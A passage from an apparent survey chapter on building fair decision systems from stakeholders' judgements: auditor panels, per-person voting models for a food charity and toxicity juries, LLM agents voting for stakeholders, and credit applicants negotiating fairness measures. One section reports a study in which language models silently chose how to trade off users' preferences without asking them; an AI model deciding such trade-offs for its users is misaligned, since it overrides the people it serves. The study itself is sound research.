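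Shah also shows how to satisfy such constraints without changing any decisions. Moving every score nine tenths of the way towards 0.5 turns scores of 0.70 and 0.30 into 0.52 and 0.48. The gap falls from 0.40 to 0.04, but a court that detains everyone above 0.5 still detains the first defendant and releases the second. In Shah's test, this eliminated all observed violations and left accuracy at 68.1%, though the scores became much less informative. A panel that sees only scores could approve the result. This method does not work in Jung and colleagues' framework, where the probability determines the label directly, so moving it towards 0.5 makes the labels more random.

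### One model for two standards

Shah's analysis also lets us compare the loss from following one standard with that from following two at once. For example, five defendants might have risk scores of 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. One community considers the first and second alike, and the third and fourth. Another considers the second and third alike, and the fourth and fifth. Both allow scores to differ by up to 0.05 between defendants they consider alike.

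A model that follows only one community has to move scores by just 0.10. For example, to follow the first community, it can change 0 and 0.25 to 0.10 and 0.15. A global model that follows both communities has to keep each of the four gaps between neighbouring scores to at most 0.05, so the first and last scores can be at most 0.20 apart. It has to move them from 0 and 1 to 0.40 and 0.60, a change of 0.40 each, which is four times as far.

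Neither community said that the first and last defendants were alike, yet the global model must treat them almost alike because the two sets of judgements form a chain. Shah proves that the loss in performance from satisfying several standards can be up to n − 1 times the largest loss from satisfying one of them, where n is the number of people scored. This is the worst case; the multiple is much smaller if the standards overlap or allow larger gaps. Developers still have reason to calculate the loss from combining standards before they promise to respect all of them.

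Asking people to compare similarities could make each standard easier to learn. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) ask whether one person is more similar to a second or a third, and use the answers to estimate a measure of similarity. They prove that their algorithm quickly converges on the true measure. This result is useful if there is one true measure, as there might be for a single consistent person, but two communities may not share one.

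### Who sits on the panel

None of these methods determines whose judgements to collect. The students in Jung and colleagues' study were not affected by COMPAS, and the researchers warn against drawing policy conclusions from the results. They suggest that a real application might ask prison inmates. Bechavod's example panel for a public lender has financial experts and ethicists but no borrowers. Shah treats who sits on the panel as a separate design choice, and how to combine different communities' rules as a further moral choice.

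Bechavod and Roth argue that a well-chosen panel can reduce the biases of any single auditor, and that people will agree more easily on a panel than on one person. Both claims are plausible, but they are assumptions. The theorems hold even if an adversary picks the panel, so they apply equally to a representative panel and to one chosen to approve whatever the court already does.

The choice of members can matter as much as the voting rule. In the example with five auditors and q at 0.6, Carla casts the deciding vote and the largest acceptable gap is 0.25. If someone as strict as Amy replaces Emma, Bill casts the deciding vote and the largest acceptable gap falls to 0.15. Lowering q to 0.4 would have the same effect on the original panel.

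## Models of individual people that vote on food donations and online comments

A panel of auditors has to look at every batch of decisions, which is impractical for a charity or website that makes hundreds of decisions a day. If a model of each person votes instead, each person only has to give enough judgements to train their model.

### A vote about self-driving cars

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, developed the idea for the case where a self-driving car's brakes fail and every option will kill someone. Visitors to a website called Moral Machine had compared pairs of such accidents, which differed in the number of victims and in their age, gender, health and species. The data contain about 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, or 14 per person. The method fits a model of each person's preferences, merges these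 into one summary model, and uses that model to choose among the car's options.

The models are merged to save time. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2020) explain in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* that a car that has to react in a split second cannot consult 1.3 million models. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that with their type of summary model, nearly every common voting rule accepts the option that the summary scores highest. The choice of voting rule therefore makes little difference, but only because the merging has already determined how much each view counts.

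*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) questions the merging step, which averages the weights in people's models, because averaging can give a minority less than its proportional share of decisions. Suppose three quarters of voters care only about the number of victims and one quarter only about their age. The averaged weights are 0.75 for number and 0.25 for age, so when the two groups disagree, the minority's choice wins only if the difference in age is more than three times the difference in number (with both on a scale from 0 to 1). If every combination of differences is equally likely, that happens in about 17% of disputes, although the minority makes up 25% of the voters.

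Keeping the models separate would not help this minority if the models decided by majority vote, because the minority would lose every dispute. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) looks for voting rules that share out influence over a series of decisions, and tests them on the Moral Machine data with one model per country voting. Under such a rule, a quarter of the voters could expect to win about a quarter of the disputes.

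### How a food charity's stakeholders built their models

Some of the same researchers then worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that collects surplus food from shops and other donors. Its dispatchers choose an organisation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, to receive each donation, and a volunteer drives the food there. One dispatcher handles over 100 donations on a busy day. The charity wanted to reduce that workload and to spread donations more evenly, because 20% of recipient organisations were getting 70% of them.

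Those aims can conflict with volunteers' interest in short drives. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient can leave less for poorer neighbourhoods. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, asked the stakeholders to settle the trade-off. They recruited 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. Fifteen completed every individual session over the course of a year.

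Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. The descriptions gave the travel time, the number of clients, the donations each organisation had recently received, and the income, poverty and access to food in its area. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation, which might have prompted guesses about the clients' race, gender or age.

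A participant's model gives each recipient a score by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding up the results. It assumes that people choose the higher score most of the time, with some random variation. If that variation is as large as Noothigattu and colleagues assumed, the probability of choosing recipient A over B is:

P(A over B) = Φ(score of A − score of B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into 50% and a difference of 1 into 84%. Suppose someone's weights are 2 for poverty and −1.5 for travel time, with both features on a scale from 0 to 1. A recipient with a poverty value of 0.8 and a travel time value of 0.6 scores 0.7, and one with values of 0.4 and 0.2 scores 0.5. The model then predicts that this person will choose the first recipient 58% of the time. Training adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit the person's answers as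 well as possible.

In a second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules for the same features, and 13 later answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their first model. The researchers then tested the trained model and the written rules on 50 new comparisons. They showed each participant graphs of the two models and every case in which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant, without revealing which model was which. Ten of the 15 participants chose the trained model to represent them, and five chose their own rules.

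For the 14 participants with complete results, the trained models predicted 83% of answers on average and the handwritten rules predicted 78%, but accuracy varied widely between people. One volunteer's trained model was right only 56% of the time, little better than chance, while that person's own rules were right 80% of the time. With only the trained model, this volunteer's vote would have barely reflected their views.

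Participants did not always choose the more accurate model. One, who ran a shelter and food pantry, chose his own rules, which predicted 76% of his answers, over the model trained on his answers, which predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. A staff member chose the trained model because she thought it more realistic. Her rules favoured poorer areas, while her answers to the comparisons put more weight on travel time. The same person can therefore hold two defensible views, and the way a developer asks affects which one that person's model uses to vote.

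### Borda voting

When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks all the available recipients, and the system combines the rankings with the Borda count. With m recipients, the first in each ranking gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to 0. The recipient with the most points wins.

Suppose a staff member, a recipient organisation and a volunteer each have a model, and four organisations could take a donation. The staff member's and recipient organisation's models rank a food pantry first because it has waited longest. The volunteer's model ranks it last because it is far away. The last column uses Lee and colleagues' weights for these groups: 46 for staff, 24 for recipient organisations and 19 for volunteers.

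| Option | Staff member | Recipient organisation | Volunteer | Equal votes | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food pantry | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 210 |
| Shelter | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 197 |
| After-school club | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 84 |
| Senior centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 43 |

With equal votes the shelter wins, although two of the three voters prefer the pantry. Under Borda, options do better when nobody ranks them low, so the volunteer's low ranking of the pantry hurts it more than one vote against it would in a straight choice between the two. The weights reverse the result. Removing options could also reverse it. If the club and the senior centre were closed that day, the pantry would beat the shelter by two points to one, even with equal votes.

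Lee and colleagues chose Borda partly because it tolerates errors in the models. Kahng and colleagues studied which voting rules would probably give the same result on predicted rankings as on people's true ones. They proved that if one option leads another by a moderate margin in average Borda points, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also proved that a large family of rules based on pairwise majorities does not have this guarantee. For example, if 12 of 23 people prefer the shelter to the pantry, one wrong prediction can reverse the majority. The same error may change the Borda totals by only a few points when each person ranks hundreds of recipients.

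The proof treats errors as random and independent from person to person, but some errors in the food study were not. Participants complained, for example, that trained models had learned rules they disagreed with, and such a mistake will not cancel out if many models share it. Kahng and colleagues also put the models' accuracy at about 90%, higher than the 83% average in Lee and colleagues' test.

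### Who got how many votes

All but one participant thought a group's voting power should depend on its role. The average of their proposed shares gave 46% to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Thirteen of 15 participants gave staff the most because staff run the operation and know all of it. Nearly everyone, including the donors, put donors last or tied for last because their involvement ends when the food leaves the building.

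The researchers divided each group's share of the vote equally among its members. Each of the three staff members had about 15% of the total vote, roughly five times as much as one recipient organisation and eight times as much as one donor. Concentrating votes also makes the result more sensitive to errors, because a mistake in one staff member's model affects about 15% of the vote. With these weights, the 23 models average out random errors only about as well as 12 equally weighted models would.

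Staff also influence the outcome after the vote. The system shows the dispatcher the 12 highest-ranked recipients and each group's average ranking of them, and the dispatcher makes the final choice. Most participants welcomed this because a dispatcher may know things that the model leaves out. But one volunteer noticed that staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors she cared about most. She still called the algorithm fair, but she trusted the charity less than before.

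Lee and colleagues built no models of the people who eat the food. They explain that these clients usually do not know where the food comes from, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead, which is a weak substitute on questions where staff and clients might disagree, such as whether large organisations should get more food.

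### Effects on donations and distance

Lee and colleagues ran the finished system on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with what the dispatchers had done.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations going to the bottom half of recipients | About 5% | About 20% |
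| Gini index (0 is perfect equality, 100 is maximum inequality) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The models spread donations more evenly, sent more of them to poorer areas and still shortened the typical trip. Choosing recipients at random would have spread donations more evenly than the models did, with a Gini index of 32, but would not have favoured poorer areas.

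Voting may not have caused these gains. Lee and colleagues attribute the dispatchers' uneven record partly to memory, because dispatchers tended to pick organisations they had used recently. Any consistent rule that counts past donations would correct this. All the participants' models favoured shorter trips and needier recipients, and differed mainly in how they balanced the factors, so one person's model, or an average of all 23, might have done as well. The researchers did not test either. The simulation also applied only some of the constraints that dispatchers face.

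The models changed how staff understood the other groups. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely, and some gave recipients' needs as much weight as travel time. One staff member concluded that the charity had been hearing mainly from people who complain.

### Juries for online comments

People disagree more sharply about whether an online comment is toxic. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used a dataset in which 17,280 annotators rated 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with five ratings for each comment. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two annotators of the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time. A standard classifier trained on combined ratings gives one answer per comment and tends to follow the largest group of annotators.

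Gordon and colleagues' model predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment. It combines three embeddings, or lists of numbers, which represent the comment's text, the groups the annotator belongs to, and the individual annotator. The group embedding lets the model use ratings from similar people, which it needs because most annotators rated only 20 comments. The individual embedding captures how an annotator's ratings differ from those of their groups.

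The model's predictions were off by an average of 0.61 points on the five-level scale, compared with 0.90 for the standard classifier. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

The developer or moderator then sets up a jury, usually of 12 seats, and can specify one or more characteristics for each seat, such as gender, race or political affiliation. The system draws 100 juries at random from the annotators who match, predicts every juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. The verdict is the median of the 100 averages. If there were only five juries, with averages of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.9, the median would be 1.1 and the comment would count as toxic. The moderator would also see that two of the five juries did not find it toxic.

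Averaging the jurors' ratings gives strong reactions more weight than a majority vote does. If nine jurors rate a comment 0 and three rate it 4, the average is 1 and the comment counts as toxic, but under a majority vote it would not. Averaging may be right for harassment, which often hurts a few people badly while others hardly notice. But the decision to average, like the selection of jurors, is a choice about whose view prevails.

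The software can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict. Suppose six jurors come from a group with a predicted rating of 0.6 and six from a group with a predicted rating of 1.1. The average is 0.85, so the comment is not toxic. Reversing the verdict requires moving four seats from the first group to the second, which raises the average to 1.02. If moving one seat were enough, a moderator would have good reason to review the comment personally.

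### How often the verdict changed

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to compose juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed the choices of 16. Compared with the original dataset's annotators, who were 74% White, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. On average, a moderator's jury reached a different verdict from the standard classifier on 13.6% of comments. Annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time on those comments, compared with 37.2% on the others.

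The 13.6% reflects both the more diverse juries and a different model. The jury model predicts average ratings better than the standard classifier even when the mix of annotators stays the same, so some verdicts would have changed with a jury that was 74% White. Running the jury model with the dataset's original mix would separate the two effects, but Gordon and colleagues do not report that comparison.

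### Does a jury seat stereotype its holder?

Reserving a jury seat for a Black woman seems to assume that Black women think alike. Gordon and colleagues take this objection seriously and call the mistake an ecological fallacy, inferring an individual's views from a group's average. They reply that their system models individuals rather than groups. When they removed the individual embedding and left only the group information, the average error rose from 0.61 to 0.81. Knowing the individual accounted for about two thirds of the improvement over the standard classifier. The interface also shows where each juror falls within their group, and blocks groups with too few annotators to fill the juries.

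The reply works for predictions, but it does not fully answer the objection to choosing jurors by identity. Gordon and colleagues concede that a single verdict can hide disagreement within a group, because the system reports the median jury and leaves out outliers. If women disagree about a comment as much as everyone else does, reserving six seats for women will hardly change the verdict, but it may give the impression that women have approved it.

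Another defence of giving some groups more jury seats is that people targeted by harassment deserve a say in what counts as harassment, whether or not they agree with one another. Seven of the moderators gave a group more seats because it had relevant experience, and six because it was marginalised or had been harmed in the past. This defence does not depend on predicting opinions, and it can hold even when the jury's verdict stays the same.

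### Two ways to hand out votes

The systems give control to different people.

| | Moral Machine system | WeBuildAI | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a model | 1.3 million website visitors | 23 stakeholders | 17,280 annotators |
| Judgements per person | About 14 | 40 to 150 | 20 or more |
| Do people check their own model? | No | Yes, if they stay long enough | No |
| Who sets the weights | Nobody; all count equally | The participants | Whoever composes the jury |
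| How the system combines views | Averages the models | Weighted Borda count | Median of the juries' averages |

In WeBuildAI, people knew they were shaping a policy, inspected the model that would vote for them, and helped decide how much its vote would count. The process takes each person hours, and the 15 who finished were volunteers willing to give that time. Jury learning needs only a dataset that records who gave each rating, so a platform can apply it to thousands of people at once. But those people do not choose when their models are used on a jury and cannot correct a model that gets their views wrong.

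The two systems differ even more in who controls the weights. In jury learning, a moderator chooses the jury's composition and can give a minority most of the seats, which averaging everyone's opinions would not do. The moderator can also exclude a group entirely, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. They recommend that platforms publish the composition of their juries and let stakeholders challenge it. They also suggest that stakeholders could choose the jury together, which would combine WeBuildAI's way of setting weights with jury learning's larger pool of voters.

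### Agents that vote for stakeholders

Recent work on recommender systems, which suggest products, jobs or places to visit, replaces the trained model of a person with an agent built on a large language model. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each stakeholder in a travel recommender at least one agent. The traveller's agent looks for places the traveller will like, a provider's agent seeks attention for local businesses, and a third agent might try to limit overcrowding. Each agent ranks the options, and a voting rule such as Borda combines the rankings. Developers learn the stakeholders' values from surveys, interviews or written descriptions, and write them into the agents' instructions.

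These agents represent roles, so they take less work to build than 23 individual models, but they bring back the problem that jury learning was meant to avoid. A single volunteer agent at 412 Food Rescue would probably have given most weight to short drives, because staff believed volunteers wanted them.

*From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), by Forster, Autischer and colleagues, applies the design to job matching, with agents for the candidate, the company and the regulator. According to the paper, Borda tends to give niche objectives more of a chance, while Condorcet methods, which look for the option that beats every other in pairwise majority votes, favour matches with majority support. The food pantry in the earlier example is a Condorcet winner that loses under Borda with equal votes. If the result fails a fairness threshold, the system would try other ways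 of allocating agents and combining their rankings. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has something close to a veto over the agents' votes. Both papers describe designs but do not test them.

Instead of voting, agents can negotiate in words, or a language model can mediate between them. *Negotiative Alignment* (2025) argues for negotiation, based on a study in which 35 Montreal residents, including wheelchair users and older people, rated and ranked 20 urban sites. Their disagreements were systematic and partly reflected personal experience of safety and accessibility. Averaging such ratings can hide the fact that a wheelchair user can't use a square, whereas a negotiator could explain why and ask for a ramp.

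Forster, Müllner and colleagues summarise the one direct comparison they found, by Uchoa and colleagues (2026). Mediation by a language model sometimes favoured marginalised groups, while numerical aggregation tended to maximise overall benefit. The evidence is thin because the comparison used only one aggregation method and its stakeholders were artificial profiles of people in education. An aggregation rule that protects the worst-off voter might also have favoured marginalised groups. Forster and colleagues also warn that agents who speak first or argue more fluently can dominate a discussion. Fluency does not affect the result of a Borda count, and anyone can check the sum.

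### When a language model picks the rule

A mediator that turns several people's preferences into one recommendation has to weigh them against each other, even if nobody has told it how. *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026) lists several families of rules for this. Consensus-based rules use everyone's ratings, majority-based rules use only the most popular options, and a third family is based on extremes, such as the least satisfied member. Suppose two friends rate one film 10 and 4, and another 6 and 6. Adding the ratings favours the first film by 14 to 12, but the "least misery" rule, which compares the lowest ratings, favours the second by 6 to 4.

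*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) gave 1,200 such conflicts to three language models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. When the request did not mention who should choose the rule, the models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of cases, in effect settling the trade-off without consulting the users. When users told a model to choose a reasonable method itself, it always made a recommendation, but the models differed in how often their choices matched each rule. All three applied both rules perfectly when told to, so poor arithmetic does not explain the differences.

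An earlier comparison, *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025), found a similar pattern. Recommendations from Google's Gemma 3 came closest to a rule that follows the most enthusiastic member of the group, while the other language models' recommendations did not. A charity that switched language models might therefore change whose preferences decide the outcome, without anyone deciding to change the policy.

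A developer can avoid this by choosing the rule in advance and having ordinary software do the calculation. *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (2025) had language models carry out the rules themselves, and according to Du, their performance depended on how complex the group was. Du's perfect scores came from groups of two people with five options, far fewer than the 23 voters and hundreds of recipients in the food study.

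Users can also tell the models not to decide how to trade off their preferences. When given this instruction, the models made a recommendation in only one of 3,600 conflicts. In almost all the others, the models explained which option each approach would favour and asked users which approach they wanted.

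## Credit applicants who negotiated a shared fairness measure

When users choose which rule a language model applies, they still have to agree on an answer. Luo and colleagues developed EARN Fairness (explain, ask, review, negotiate) to help people agree on a fairness measure. They tried it with 18 people who had no training in AI. The participants learned how eight measures work, ranked their favourites alone and then met in three teams to settle on a shared choice.

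### Private rankings

The participants examined a model trained on the German Credit data. Each spent an hour with a researcher and an interactive tool, which showed the measures as charts and let them open the applications behind each result. They could also change some of the model's decisions and see how the scores changed.

The six measures that compared groups were demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds, conditional statistical parity, predictive equality (equal false positive rates) and the outcome test (an equal share of approvals that prove correct). Participants could apply these to one attribute at a time or to subgroups, such as young women. The two individual measures were consistency and counterfactual fairness. The tool tested counterfactual fairness by changing the entry for age, gender or foreign-worker status.

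Seven people ranked conditional statistical parity first, six ranked counterfactual fairness first and five ranked consistency first. Equal opportunity and equalised odds each had one first-place vote. These votes total 20 because two people ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency joint first and are counted twice. Nobody ranked demographic parity first, though two people ranked it third.

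People who liked conditional statistical parity wanted to compare similar applicants. One participant with a management job, for example, wanted comparisons with other managers. People who liked counterfactual fairness said that age, gender and foreign-worker status should not matter. One critic replied that changing these entries has little effect on the model's results because the model gives them almost no weight, even though its results differ between age groups. Five people objected to consistency because they saw no neutral way to measure how similar two applicants are.

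Participants also set thresholds. For single attributes, they accepted gaps between groups of 0% to 30%, with an average of 9.3%. For subgroups, the range was 0% to 32% and the average was 13%. The lowest score they would accept on an individual measure ranged from 70% to 100%, with an average of 92.4%. Luo and colleagues write that no two people set the same three thresholds, but their table shows one pair who did.

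### Three teams, three ways to negotiate

The researchers put people with similar rankings in different teams, so that each team would have something to negotiate. They told the teams that every member should approve the result, and otherwise stayed out of the discussion.

Team 1 worked mainly by majority vote. Its members chose subgroups over single groups, dropped the three least popular measures and narrowed the choice to conditional statistical parity or counterfactual fairness. Then they split three to three. One man complained that group measures favour some applicants over others with the same income. Another thought that equity between groups mattered more for society, and he proposed a compromise, which the team accepted. The lender would first check the model with conditional statistical parity. If an applicant complained, the lender would reassess that person using counterfactual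 fairness.

In team 2, each member presented and defended their three favourite measures. Nobody changed their mind, and explaining their choices seems to have hardened people's positions. A vote also failed because the team accepted only unanimous decisions. A woman who had left conditional statistical parity off her own list broke the deadlock by suggesting that they use it to group applicants and then apply an individual measure within the groups. Five members wanted counterfactual fairness for the second step, while the sixth wanted both that and consistency. The team adopted both.

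A few people dominated Team 3's debate. Three members supported counterfactual fairness and two supported conditional statistical parity. The leading speaker for counterfactual fairness argued that a model should eliminate bias first and consider employment and other qualifications afterwards. The team accepted this and put counterfactual fairness first, followed by conditional statistical parity for subgroups defined by at least age and gender.

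The sixth member of team 3 missed the session. He had ranked conditional statistical parity first and left counterfactual fairness off his list, so his presence would probably have made the sides equal. The team's chosen order may therefore have depended partly on who attended.

### Did the discussion change the result?

The private rankings offer a comparison. Luo and colleagues suggest giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, much like a Borda count. Across all 18 people, conditional statistical parity gets 36 points, consistency 23 and counterfactual fairness 21. The same calculation for the people who attended each team session gives:

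| Team | Conditional statistical parity | Counterfactual fairness | Consistency | What the team agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 8 | 7 | Conditional statistical parity, then counterfactual fairness |
| 2 | 12 | 7 | 7 | Conditional statistical parity, then both individual measures |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 7 | Counterfactual fairness, then conditional statistical parity |

Conditional statistical parity would have won on points in every team. Team 3 put counterfactual fairness first, although it came third on points, which shows that the method of reaching agreement affected the choice. The points result isn't necessarily right, because half of the 18 participants ranked an individual measure first, and a points system splits their support between two such measures.

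It is harder to tell whether people were persuaded or just gave way, because Luo and colleagues describe no second private ranking after the meetings. The woman who broke team 2's deadlock had earlier criticised conditional statistical parity because age influences credit history and employment. She may have come to like the measure or just wanted to get the team moving.

All three teams ended with a group measure and an individual measure, but this is weak evidence that lay people generally want both, because the design made the teams alike. For example, three participants who had given identical top-three lists were each placed in a different team. The instructions also called for unanimous approval and allowed teams to define a new measure. Combining the two sides' favourites is an obvious way for a divided team to finish when it has about an hour to talk.

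A shared measure may also be too simple to capture what people want. In a follow-up study by Luo and colleagues, 18 participants wrote their own fairness criteria, an average of 2.6 each.

### Where the two measures disagree

Combining the measures lets both sides keep the one they prefer, but it does not settle what to do when the measures require different decisions. Suppose 100 employed men and 100 employed women apply for loans, and the lender approves everyone with at least €5,000 in savings. Sixty of the men and 45 of the women have that much. Another 12 men and 10 women have between €4,000 and €5,000.

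| Rule | Men approved | Women approved | Gap | Decisions that change with the entry for gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €5,000 for everyone | 60 | 45 | 15 points | 0 of 200 |
| €5,000 for men, €4,000 for women | 60 | 55 | 5 points | 22 of 200 |
| The same, after 12 men complain and win | 72 | 55 | 17 points | 0 of 200 |

The first rule passes the counterfactual test but leaves a large gap between employed men and employed women. Under team 1's agreement, the lender might lower the cut-off for women, which narrows the gap to 5 points. A man with €4,500 could then complain that the lender would have approved him as a woman, and under the second half of the compromise the lender would have to approve him on review. If all 12 men in his position complain, the gap grows to 17 points, larger than at the start.

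Under Team 3's order, the lender instead keeps one cut-off for everyone, because lowering it for women would fail the first test. The lender could satisfy both measures by ignoring savings or approving everyone, but would probably lose money.

This example may not contain a conflict, depending on details the teams apparently left open. The tool calculated conditional statistical parity separately for job, savings, employment and credit history. If the legitimate feature is savings instead of employment, the first rule passes both tests, because men and women with equal savings get equal decisions.

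The teams' thresholds would also matter, but Luo and colleagues report no shared ones. Judging by the subgroup thresholds that members of team 1 had set individually, three would accept a gap of 15 points and three would not. The team could therefore agree on both measures and still disagree on whether the model is fair.

*On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) warns that enforcing equal approval rates can often seriously violate individual fairness, and looks for conditions under which the two are compatible. Where they conflict, it proposes keeping the individual constraints and accepting some inequality between groups. In *Fairness trade-offs in hiring*, Burda and van Otterloo (2026) use an illustrative dataset to show that the measures people favour can conflict in practice.

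Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle. He attributes the conflict to applying fairness measures without asking where the unfairness in a particular case comes from. In the savings example, the lender would have to ask why fewer women have €5,000. If employers paid them less for the same work, a lower cut-off corrects for that, but the case for one is weaker if the women are younger and have had less time to save.

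The answer also affects what counterfactual fairness requires. The tool changed only the entry for gender, whereas a fuller, causal test would consider how the woman's whole file would differ if she were a man. If unequal pay explains the difference, a woman with €4,500 might have saved €5,500 as a man. The lower cut-off for women could then be counterfactually fair, while the single cut-off would not be. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) shows that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a group measure under certain causal conditions. For example, that measure is demographic parity in a common type of case in which the records measure the outcome with error.

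This gives divided teams a factual question to investigate, which may be more productive than defending measures in the abstract. But the German Credit data do not record why applicants' savings differ. Two people could agree on the cause and still disagree about whether a lender should correct for it.

### Training a model on the compromise

Luo and colleagues did not retrain a model on any team's agreement, so nobody saw how the compromises would affect actual decisions. Before training such a model, a developer would have to define "first" and "then" precisely.

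In the follow-up study, Luo and colleagues let participants combine measures in several ways. Participants could require a model to pass all the measures or just one, or they could apply the second measure only if the model cannot meet the first. They could also give each measure a weight between 0 and 1. All eight combinations they built required the model to pass every measure. None of the options quite matches team 1's idea, which uses the second measure for appeals by individuals.

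Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, show how to train with weights. The model minimises one quantity:

average prediction error − λ × (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w₈R₈)

Each R is a fairness score, a ratio between the disadvantaged and the advantaged group, where 1 is parity. Each w is the weight stakeholders give that score. λ determines how much fairness counts relative to accuracy.

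Suppose two models are equally accurate. Model A scores 0.90 on an individual fairness measure and 0.80 on a group measure, while model B scores 0.80 and 0.95. Model A has the higher weighted score, 0.89 to 0.815, if the individual measure gets a weight of 0.9 and the group measure 0.1, but B is ahead by 0.875 to 0.85 if the weights are equal.

The eight scores come from three choices. The first is whether to compare groups or matched pairs of people. The second is whether to treat existing differences in merit between groups as legitimate or as something to correct. The third is whether to look at predictions for everyone or only for people in the positive class, such as borrowers who would repay.

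In their health-care example, Rahman and colleagues predict which patients will have at least ten medical visits in a year. They assume that health-care providers want white and non-white patients with similar health, all of whom will really need frequent care, to get similar predictions. Public health officials are assumed to want equal average predictions for white and non-white patients overall. With λ fixed at 2, the results were:

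| Weight on the providers' measure | Weight on the officials' measure | Providers' score | Officials' score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.91 | Not reported | 82.26% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 84.69% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 85.07% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 85.41% |
| 0 | 1 | Not reported | 0.96 | 84.56% |

Accuracy was about 86.6% without any fairness term. Rahman and colleagues call the compromises comparatively mild, which is reasonable for accuracy. The three mixed settings differ by less than one percentage point.

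Equal weights do not give the two sides equal losses. Compared with the scores each side gets when it has all the weight, the providers lose 0.10 and the officials lose 0.03. With weights of 0.9 for the providers and 0.1 for the officials, both lose 0.04. Rahman and colleagues label that setting as dominated by the providers, though by this standard it is the most even of the three. Stakeholders who negotiate over weights alone could therefore agree to something quite different from what they intended, and would do better to look at the resulting scores.

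No providers or officials took part. Rahman and colleagues assigned one measure to each role based on the literature, and they call these assignments hypothetical. They chose the weights to illustrate the trade-off and left user studies for future work. The example therefore shows that the method can produce a range of compromises, but not that real stakeholders would accept any of them.

A weighted sum also fits the credit teams' agreements only loosely, because a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on the other. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the providers' score falls to 0.72, and the sum does not count this as a failure. A team that wants a model to pass both measures should set a minimum for each and maximise accuracy within those limits. The sum also keeps increasing after a ratio passes 1, when the disadvantaged group has become the favoured one, so a developer might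 need to cap the ratio.

Of the eight scores, the one closest to conditional statistical parity compares groups at similar levels of merit. Counterfactual fairness is not among the eight, and the nearest substitute compares real people from different groups who have similar merit. Both scores require the developer to estimate merit from features that seem fair. Rahman and colleagues use credit history for the German Credit data, but the woman who broke team 2's deadlock had objected to relying on credit history because it differs between age groups.

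A system can also use stakeholders' preferences after training. *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) gives each stakeholder a reward function that scores every combination of a decision and an outcome from 0 to 1. An ordinary model predicts how likely each outcome is. The system then calculates each stakeholder's expected reward for every possible decision, and a "compromise function" chooses a decision.

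Adding up the scores and protecting whoever does worst can lead to different decisions, as with the two friends choosing a film. Vineis and colleagues compare several functions and select one using metrics that users choose and prioritise. Users don't have to weight fairness measures during training, but they must still decide how to rank the compromises.

### Seeing the trade-offs before choosing

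The credit teams could see how one model scored on each measure, but not how much accuracy or profit would be lost with a fairer model. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) propose showing stakeholders the available trade-offs before they choose a policy. Their method also replaces fairness scores with estimates of what each decision is worth to the people involved.

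The developer first assigns a gain or loss to every combination of decision and outcome, separately for the lender and the applicants. An applicant might gain 10 from a loan they repay, lose 5 from one they default on, and get 0 if refused. If half of a group's applicants get loans and repay them, and a tenth get loans and default, the group's average gain is 4.5. The developer calculates these averages for many possible policies and discards a policy if another does better on one goal and no worse on the other, and stakeholders then choose from the remaining policies.

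They also need a standard for comparing groups. Gupta and colleagues use two. The egalitarian standard minimises the differences between groups, while the Rawlsian standard, named after the philosopher John Rawls, maximises the average gain of the group that does worst. An invented example shows how far apart they can be:

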